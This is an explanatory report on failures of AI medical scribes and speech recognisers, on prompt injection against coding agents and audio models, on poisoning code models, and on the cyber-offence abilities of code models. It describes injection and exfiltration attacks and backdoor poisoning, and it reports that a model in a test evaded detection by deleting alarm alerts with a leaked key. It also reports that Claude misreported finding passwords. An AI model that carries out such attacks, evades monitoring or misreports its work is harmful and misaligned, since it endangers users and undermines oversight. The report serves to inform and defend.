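The study's biggest gap is that no doctor wrote notes for the same consultations for comparison. Doctors make mistakes too. In an earlier survey, one in four adults had noticed errors in their NHS records (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). Two of the comparisons that Fox and colleagues cite favour human notes. In one, a scribe company's own study, reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes for the same visits. In the other, 30 raters who didn't know who had written the notes scored those from 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases, and the AI notes scored lower on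 every measure. However, doctors are probably more careful when writing up five test cases than at the end of a full clinic.

### What patients and doctors have noticed

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began to study AI scribes after people complained to its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 volunteered accounts. In one, a health worker found a wrong diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

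Stanciuc relays several more cases from the watchdog. One scribe dropped the first word from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient read that they had nerve damage of the kind found in multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The word "null" could have been lost in either step, but the Prozac instruction is hard to explain as a mishearing.

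These accounts can't show how often such errors occur. They also make patients seem better at catching errors than they are, because Healthwatch would never hear about an error that a doctor corrected before signing. But they show that some serious errors get past the doctor's review.

Doctors who use AI scribes mostly like them, even though they regularly see errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports on an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these users, 80% said it saved them time on documentation and 55% rated its notes as better than their usual ones. However, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% of all users reported frequent errors with significant or critical implications. These figures include only errors that the doctors noticed.

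Official reports are much rarer. The British medical devices regulator received only five about scribes in the year to a recent May, according to data from the trade publication HSJ, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. Experts told HSJ that many providers didn't know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are immature. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation into how scribes may contribute to harm, with a report due in summer 2027.

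Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes the provincial government had recommended regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information, according to an Ars Technica article that highplainsdem (2026) reposted as *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

### What doctors gain

Scribes give doctors some relief from paperwork, and randomised trials support this. In a two-month trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a scribe from Nabla, or work as usual.

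| Result compared with usual practice | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | 1.7% less (could be chance) | 9.5% less |
| Work and burnout score, from 10 to 50 (higher is better) | 2.8 points higher | 2.7 points higher |
| Share of visits in which doctors used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |

The time savings are averages over all visits, including the two-thirds in which doctors didn't use the scribe, so the saving per recorded visit may be larger. The wellbeing scores came from surveys of doctors who knew whether they had a scribe, which makes them less reliable than the time measurements. Asked how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, users of both products gave average answers close to "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Because it was short and took place at a single institution, it can't give a good estimate of rare serious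 harm.

In a second randomised trial, clinicians spent about 22 minutes less on documentation each day and reported less exhaustion, with no loss of note quality (Consultant360, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). A much longer, non-randomised study of five American hospitals found a similar saving of 16 minutes a day, or 10% (RheumNow, 2026). Clinicians who used the scribe in over half of their visits saved the most time (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*).

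Patients can benefit as well. A study of nine NHS services in London found that scribes shortened appointments and gave patients and doctors more time to interact. One person told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Exhausted doctors also make mistakes, so a scribe with a moderate error rate could still make care safer overall, though none of these trials measured whether it did.

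### Who is responsible for catching errors?

Britain relies mainly on the doctor to catch a scribe's errors. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained when a scribe counts as a medical device. A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device. Nor is one that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions that someone mentioned by name. A scribe becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

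Whether software counts as a device depends more on its maker's stated purpose than on the technology. In one of the agency's examples, a summarising scribe becomes a device only when its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even though the software and its errors don't change.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a summary can influence treatment whatever the software's maker intends, because the software has already selected which facts to include. The college adds that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of suppliers. It expects doctors and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors.

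Even under the earlier rule, a Class I scribe could reach hospitals without an independent test, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body. But makers of all medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents, and most scribes now fall outside that duty. This may be the more important loss, given how few incidents reach the regulator.

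NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* notes that suppliers must still meet a clinical safety standard for all digital health products. It tells hospitals to have users approve every output, to obtain evidence of the supplier's error rate and to audit notes regularly. The error rate may not help much, because the guidance doesn't set a standard for counting errors. Judging by the experiment with strict and lenient reviewers, a supplier could truthfully report either 28% or 97% for the same notes.

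The bigger weakness is the assumption that doctors will catch the errors. NHS England itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A scribe that is usually right encourages this bias, and a doctor who checks every sentence against memory loses some of the time the scribe saved. Fox and colleagues didn't measure how many errors doctors would catch before signing a note, but they cite a scribe company's study in which an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Some of the extra errors the reviewer flagged may have been trivial or not errors at all. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complain that doctors have no training in judging such products.

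Doctors remain responsible for errors in their notes. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal cases, advises them that they must make sure the notes are accurate, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. Hospitals may also be liable, and NHS England describes the law as largely untested.

The rules may change again. A national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September, and the government has promised a separate response (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). One proposal is to authorise new AI models in stages, similar to the "L" plates that learner drivers display in Britain (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*).

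According to Fox and colleagues, Australia has a similar rule to Britain's, under which a scribe becomes a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state. In August 2026, the American regulator was still collecting comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices.

### When nobody keeps the recording

Invented text in medical records first received wide attention in October 2024, when the Associated Press published an investigation of Whisper. It reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, and that the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Nabla said that it had adapted the model to medical language and was working on the problem. The investigation documented a risk to patients but no particular injuries.

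It also reported that Nabla's product deleted the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. The concern is reasonable, because a recording of a consultation contains the patient's voice and medical history, and deleted audio can't be stolen. But if the note mentions a suicide attempt and the patient denies having described one, a clinic without the recording has to choose between the patient's memory and the software's output.

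Checking a note against a saved transcript can show that the language model recorded a planned test as done, but not that the recogniser invented a sentence, because the invented sentence is in the transcript too. Hospitals also need recordings to measure a scribe's accuracy on their own patients. NHS England tells buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps the audio, the transcripts and the final notes. A clinic could limit the privacy risk by keeping the audio only until the patient has had time to read the note, if patients know the note exists and how to challenge it.

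### Police reports, courts and asylum claims

Police officers use similar products to write reports. Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and has a language model draft the report, which the officer edits and signs. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police they would not accept reports written with such tools. They described an otherwise excellent draft that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. An officer who signed it would have certified a false statement, and a defence lawyer could use that to attack the officer's credibility.

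Police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software in late 2025. One draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The error was easy to catch because nobody would believe it. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat or a confession that the officer could have mistaken for part of the incident.

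Police usually keep body-camera footage, so a defendant can in principle compare it with the report. The software's first draft is harder to obtain. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One didn't save it. Without that draft, a court can't tell which words the officer chose and which came from the software. California has since passed a law that requires police to keep the first draft and disclose the use of AI.

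Courts can't assume that human transcribers would do better than speech recognisers, particularly for some speakers. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues asked 27 certified court reporters in Philadelphia to transcribe clear recordings of sentences in African American English. The reporters got about 40% of the sentences at least partly wrong, and nearly a third of their transcriptions changed who did what, or when or where it happened. A fair test of a speech recogniser in court would therefore compare it with court reporters on the same speakers, rather than with a perfect transcript.

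In asylum cases, small differences between two accounts can make officials doubt a true story. In a trial published in 2025, the British Home Office used a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. It removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The errors arose in summarising rather than transcription, and the transcript was still available. But a caseworker who saves time by reading the summary instead of the interview is less likely to notice a wrong date, and the applicant may learn of the error only from a refusal letter.

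### Who is misheard most?

In the best-known study of unequal accuracy, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain it. The recognisers were worse at processing the sounds of Black speakers' voices, probably because their training data included too few Black speakers.

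Those products are now obsolete, and the best systems make far fewer errors on public tests. That doesn't show that the gap has closed, because an average can hide a small group. Suppose a recogniser gets 3% of words wrong for 95 patients out of 100 and 30% wrong for the other five. Its average error rate is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.35%

which looks respectable in a sales brochure. Each of the five patients still gets a transcript with nearly a third of the words wrong.

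Transcription errors are more common for people with speech impairments. Whisper invented text slightly more often for speakers with aphasia, and ordinary errors also increase when speech is slurred or strained. In 2025, the Speech Accessibility Project ran a competition using recordings of more than 500 people with conditions that affect speech. The winning system had a word error rate of 8.1%, and 12 of the 22 teams beat Whisper large-v2. Suitable training data therefore helps a great deal, but 8.1% is still several times the error rate of the best systems on public tests of English, and the AI scribe a clinic uses may not include these improvements.

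Children's speech is also harder to transcribe, because their voices are higher and their pronunciation is still developing. In *Kid-Whisper* (2023), Ahmed Adel Attia and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on children's speech and reduced its word error rate on recordings of school pupils from 13.2% to 8.6%.

The differences between languages are larger still. Meta reported in 2025 that its Omnilingual ASR could transcribe over 1,600 languages, about 500 of which had never had a speech recogniser before. It got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the 1,600. In the other 22%, roughly 350 languages, it got at least 10% wrong, which can put errors in a large share of the words. Some speakers of these languages depend on an interpreter in a hospital or an asylum interview, where staff may be tempted to use software instead.

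Evidence on how well medical scribes work for different groups is much more limited. NHS England warns that accuracy may vary with accents, regional dialects and speech disorders, and for people who speak English as a second language. It tells hospitals to confirm that a product works for their patients. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that AI-generated notes didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. Their speech therapist had already written to the practice twice about their needs, so the scribe may have added to an existing problem.

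The people whose speech a scribe most often transcribes wrongly are rarely the ones who chose to use it. A doctor trying out a scribe sees how well it transcribes the doctor's own voice and how much time it saves. A patient whose accent causes errors gets no sign of them, unlike the user of a chat system, because the doctor understood and the conversation carried on normally. Of the 2,795 people in the YouGov poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors probably didn't use one, but a patient who doesn't know about the scribe has no particular reason to check the note for its mistakes.

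## Can the code a model reads, or the sound it hears, take control of it?

A coding agent has to read files written by strangers, and a speech recogniser has to process whatever reaches the microphone. Either input can contain something that changes what the model does next. Attackers can exploit this, but it can also happen by accident, for example when a recogniser acts on a remark that one speaker made to another.

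### Instructions and material in one sequence

The safe version of the database function shown earlier passed the visitor's name separately, so the database couldn't run it as part of the query. Language models have no equivalent way to keep data separate from instructions. The user's request, the project's files and the output of every command go into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part came from, but only training makes the model treat a sentence in a file differently from the same sentence typed by the user.

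Prompt injection makes text or sound in the material a model processes pass for an instruction from the user. Developers train models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in a file or web page. This makes models less likely to obey the wrong source but can't rule it out. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because the user wants it to follow some of them, such as those in a project's setup guide.

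### What hostile text can do to a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on the project's public page, and the report also contains an unrelated instruction to fetch something private. In a chat window without tools, the worst result would usually be a misleading reply. But a coding agent inherits the developer's privileges, as Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the agent could leak the user's code, add a hidden way into the program, or delete files or a database.

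Willison calls the most dangerous combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that GitHub offered for routine project work had all three. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how anyone, even without an account with an organisation, could post a crafted issue (a public report or request) in one of its open projects and have the agent copy data from the organisation's private projects into a public comment. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, says nobody has confirmed a real attack of this kind. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports a similar weakness in a Microsoft service, where hidden text could lead an agent to use the developer's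 permissions to reach sensitive data.

In July 2025, an attacker inserted code into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker didn't have to plant text in each victim's project, because Amazon's own update delivered it. Amazon said an error in the inserted code kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected.

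### Attacks that never reach the model

Some hostile projects can run code without manipulating the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) summarises eight flaws in seven coding agents that the company Manifold Security published in September 2026. A project can carry its own Git settings, which can name a program for Git to run. The agents ran routine Git commands as they started up, so Git ran the program the project named, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code, this happened before the user had answered whether they trusted the project. OpenAI published three vulnerability notices about the same problem in Codex.

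Training the model to resist injection would not have helped, because the attack didn't require the model to read or obey anything. Heaton warns in particular against pointing an agent at an unfamiliar project to find out what it does, which many people might consider a precaution. Checking the files first may not be enough either. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme in which a clean-looking project put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk.

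Plugins, which add features to an agent, had a similar flaw. Marketplaces tie each plugin to a reviewed version, but Trent reports that four major agents never checked that the code they downloaded matched that version. Developers can fix flaws like these with an ordinary software update, but they can't fix prompt injection that way.

### How often models resist

In September 2025, GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of the injections in OpenAI's test for coding tasks, the same share as the previous model. The injections were meant to make the agent abandon its task or perform a specified action later, such as giving a set phrase as its final answer. These actions are mild compared with stealing credentials, and the test used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a human attacker would adapt when the model resisted.

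Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that scores on one test, which hid instructions in search results and the output of other tools, rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has since retired the test as too easy for recent models and now relies more on GPT-Red, a model trained to invent new attacks. The success rates in the table are for attacks hidden in outside material and come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

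| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, average per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports that the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Resistance to prompt injection evidently doesn't come from a model's size.

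OpenAI used an automated attacker of the same kind to train Astra, so the first row partly reflects training on similar attacks. The second row is a more independent test because Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the attacks. These 1,810 attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing or destroying data. Astra's improvement there is smaller but still large.

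Neither row covers coding alone. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and reported that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

The setting can matter more than any of these differences. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task but no internet connection could reach a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is still far higher than the same model's 3.77% in a different test, and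 users cannot know which test a new attack will resemble.

Attackers can also put the same text in many places with almost no effort. If it reached 1,000 agents running each model and the GPT-Red rates applied, it would succeed against about 38 running Sol and two running Astra. The damage those two could do would depend on what they could access, so sandboxes and narrow credentials still matter for a model that resists 99.79% of attacks.

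### Poisoned training code

A prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's input. Poisoned training data alters the model during training and can affect everyone who later uses it. Code models learn from public projects, which anyone can publish.

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Roei Schuster and colleagues added a few specially written files to the training data of code-completion models, including one based on GPT-2. The models then suggested insecure choices, such as a weak encryption mode, in situations the researchers had picked. The researchers could also make the bad suggestion appear mainly in files from one developer or project, where a general test of the model would probably miss it. The defences they tried were largely ineffective. In 2023, Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues showed in *TrojanPuzzle* that the malicious content could be placed in comments and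 documentation, which a scanner that removes insecure code from the training data would leave in place.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In these tests, an attacker didn't need a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens.

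The behaviour planted in that study was simple, though. A trigger phrase made the model write gibberish, and the researchers cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as putting flaws into code. If someone did plant that harder behaviour, a developer who found a missing check would have trouble telling sabotage from an ordinary mistake, because models already write insecure code in a large share of security tests.

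### A sound that silences Whisper

A sound can stop Whisper from transcribing speech, even though Whisper doesn't take instructions from a speaker the way a chat system takes them from a user. Whisper's decoder stops when it predicts the marker that ends a transcript. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that would make the decoder predict that marker first, leaving the transcript empty. They found one for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest to the medium size. Each sound lasted 0.64 seconds, resembled quiet static and worked when placed before almost any recording.

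The sounds silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of clips from a collection of audiobooks, while random noise of the same length silenced none. The clips that weren't silenced were mostly long, and their transcripts still lost at least half the words on average. A blank transcript also raises less suspicion than a garbled one, because it looks as if nobody spoke. Raina and colleagues suggest that people could use such a sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to keep a private conversation from being transcribed.

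How well a sound carried over depended on what changed:

- **Other recordings.** On talks, television programmes and short clips read by volunteers, every sound still silenced more than 92% of clips.
- **Another task.** When the researchers asked Whisper to translate instead of transcribe, the smallest model still fell silent at least 94% of the time. For the medium one, the rate ranged from 10.5% for French to 50.7% for German.
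- **Another model.** A sound made for the smallest model silenced none of the clips on three larger ones, and the medium model's sound failed on the smaller ones.

A plausible explanation for the last result is that an ordinary word sounds the same whichever model processes it, but the end marker has no real sound, so a different sound happens to act as the marker in each model. The researchers made sounds that worked on two models by training each sound against several models at once, but they couldn't find one that worked on all of them. They also needed the model's weights, which are public for Whisper.

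### Newer recognisers, and attacks through the air

Several of the same researchers then tested the attack on two recognisers built on large language models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, found that the sound now had to be longer than 0.64 seconds to work. The table shows the share of clips silenced. The last column is for Granite-Speech when it compared five candidate transcripts as it went along instead of always taking the most likely next token.

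| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio | Granite-Speech | Granite-Speech, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Comparing candidates helped Granite-Speech a good deal but made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio. Ma and colleagues also designed sounds to silence only some speakers, such as women or people speaking a certain language. A quick check using a voice outside the targeted group would miss the attack.

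All of these tests added the sound directly to the audio file. Playing it in a room is harder, because the loudspeaker, walls and microphone all distort it. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) tested 13 open models, including Whisper large-v3, with attacks that did more than silence them. When applied to audio files, the attacks inserted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript in 97.6% of attempts on average, and replaced the whole transcript in 93.4% of attempts on the eight models with a decoder. CTC models, which have no such decoder, were no safer from inserted phrases.

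When the audio was played through the air, the attack succeeded on average 91.5% of the time for inserted phrases and 89.5% for replaced transcripts. These figures cover only three models, and indoors the loudspeaker stood 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. In a moving car, the rates fell to between 73% and 83%. The attack again required full access to the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well it worked on commercial services.

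People nearby might also notice the attack. Protopopov (2026) observes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that human listeners can usually detect attacks played through the air. Liu and colleagues disguised their attacks as everyday noises, which listeners rated between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real noises. The disguised attacks sounded odd but not obviously artificial, and few people in a meeting would investigate a strange noise.

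Such manipulation can affect documents that people act on. In one demonstration, an AI note-taker wrote in its summary that the next meeting was cancelled, although nobody had said so. In another, a voice assistant's recogniser picked up an inserted phrase that was missing from Zoom's transcript of the same conversation. One possible defence is therefore to run two different recognisers and have a person listen wherever their transcripts differ. This roughly doubles the computation required, and Raina and colleagues noted in 2024 that products rarely did it.

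### When a recogniser obeys a remark

A recogniser built on a large language model can also follow spoken instructions in plain language, even when nobody is attacking it. For example, if a doctor in a hospital consultation says "please translate" to the interpreter, the recogniser may start translating instead of transcribing those words.

*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* studied this fault in four such models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR. The researchers built two sets of 500 utterances that mixed Chinese and English, one with computer-generated voices and one from real recordings. They looked at three failures: obeying a spoken instruction, obeying a written prompt that conflicted with transcription, and translating mixed-language speech without being asked. For each model and type of failure, they collected 400 examples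 per set. Because they selected only cases where the model had failed, the study can't show how often the fault occurs in normal use.

Their remedy changes how the model picks each token and requires no retraining. The software keeps only the tokens with at least 55% of the most likely token's probability, then picks the one that best fits the sound. It can therefore use the sound to choose between "please" and its Chinese translation when they are nearly tied, but it still picks the wrong token if no other token is likely enough to be kept.

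This removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the failures, depending on the model, as measured by an automatic detector. Error rates on ordinary speech changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on closer checking, only 28.8% of the 3,997 transcripts counted as repaired were faithful to the speech. Another 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors, and the rest still had the original fault or had a different one. Overall, about 13% of the failures became good transcripts. Only 17.3% of repairs were faithful on real recordings, compared with 51.5% on generated voices.

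An ordinary error may be preferable to an unrequested translation because it is more likely to look wrong. A hospital that needs the exact words would do better to keep a recogniser that can't follow instructions, or to use one to check the output of a model that can.

### Private names that surface in a transcript

Many newer recognisers accept written context, which can contain private names that the model may put in the transcript by mistake. Züfle and Niehues (2026), in *When Helpful Context Leaks*, give the example of a speaker who says "Texas" while the context mentions a confidential project called Nexus. If the recogniser writes "Nexus", everyone who receives the transcript learns that the project exists.

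Researchers tested whether a word in a speech-recognition model's context could change how it transcribed a recording. They took names from recordings of read sentences, European Parliament speeches and conference talks, and paired each with a word that differed by one or two speech sounds, which gave 679 pairs. They put the similar word in the context while the recording contained the original. Both models, Qwen2.5 Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, sometimes wrote the word from the context instead of the one in the recording.

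In models that the researchers had first trained to make good use of context, the substitution happened only when the similar word was in the prompt. It was more common when the word appeared in a full sentence, particularly one that resembled what the speaker was saying, and more common still when the model had also been fine-tuned on recordings of the private word. The words in the test weren't secret, but the same mechanism would apply to a clinic that gave its scribe the day's appointment list. If a patient mentioned a neighbour called Carver, the note might instead name Carter, another patient on the list. Züfle and Niehues add that someone could try to extract secrets by saying words that sound like them.

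Including the spoken word in the context alongside the private one greatly reduced the leakage but made transcription slightly less accurate. It also requires knowing in advance which words people will say. Fine-tuning on the specialist vocabulary and leaving it out of the prompt worked best, with high accuracy and almost no leakage. The researchers consider this unrealistic for many users, because every new name requires more training, and the same model often needs the context for another job, such as summarising the meeting. An easier precaution is to leave names out of the context if the transcript's readers aren't allowed to see them.

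## How can code models and speech recognisers be misused?

A code model or speech recogniser can do harm even when it works as its developer intended. Code models can help people break into computers, and speech recognisers can help them search conversations they had no right to record.

### From Codex to a "High" rating

In 2021, OpenAI judged that Codex did not make malware materially easier to write. Codex was poor at producing complete malicious programs, but it readily wrote useful parts, such as code that encrypts every file in a folder. Ransomware does this, and so does some backup software. OpenAI also warned that a more capable model might help produce polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its code so that security software doesn't recognise it.

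In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to real attackers. OpenAI studied severely harmful past attacks and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack many targets or stay hidden. It used one test for each skill.

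| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Break into a prepared program or machine and retrieve a secret text | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit a real flaw in a web application without seeing its source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

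OpenAI lists limitations for all three tests. Capture-the-flag exercises have a planned solution and test skills in isolation. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges. The simulated networks in Cyber Range had no defenders to notice and stop an attack, and they were less cluttered than real networks. OpenAI therefore regards success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

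The scores on the first two tests barely changed, so the new rating seems to be based mostly on Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of its 15 scenarios. In one, it noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it worked and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when told the exact memory addresses.

A scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, which is a generous standard. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass with a probability of

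1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%

An attacker who can retry freely may not mind the failures, but on a defended network each one could raise an alarm. The model failed the scenario that most directly tested whether it could avoid detection. It had at first got around this by using a key left in a log to enter the alarm system and delete the alerts, which OpenAI hadn't intended, so it closed the gap. Real networks contain similar oversights, so the trick is arguably better evidence of skill than some of the scenarios the model passed.

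GPT-5.3-Codex was less impressive in tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills. It succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, but the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100% with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High and had rated it that way as a precaution.

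### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's highest cyber rating is Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High but not Critical, because it could find flaws and write parts of exploits but couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the rating.

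By then OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because they were too easy for recent models. Astra scored 100% on their replacement, ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one it had memorised. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it discovered two zero-days during the test.

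The most direct evidence comes from laboratory tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

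Irregular's results again leave some doubt. Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios and 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 of those challenges for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its published account of the expert tests describes only two. Whether Astra clearly exceeds the threshold depends on how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. The improvement since February is much clearer, because GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios.

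### What attackers have done with coding agents

In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that got its commands from a language model instead of carrying a fixed list. It sent written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting documents from certain folders, over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight code model, and ran the commands it received. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. That November, Google's threat researchers described it as one of the first cases of malware that uses a language model while running. Another program used a model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, much as OpenAI had foreseen in 2021, although Google considered such tools immature.

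In September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the group targeted about 30 organisations and that Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Claude Code then searched networks, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

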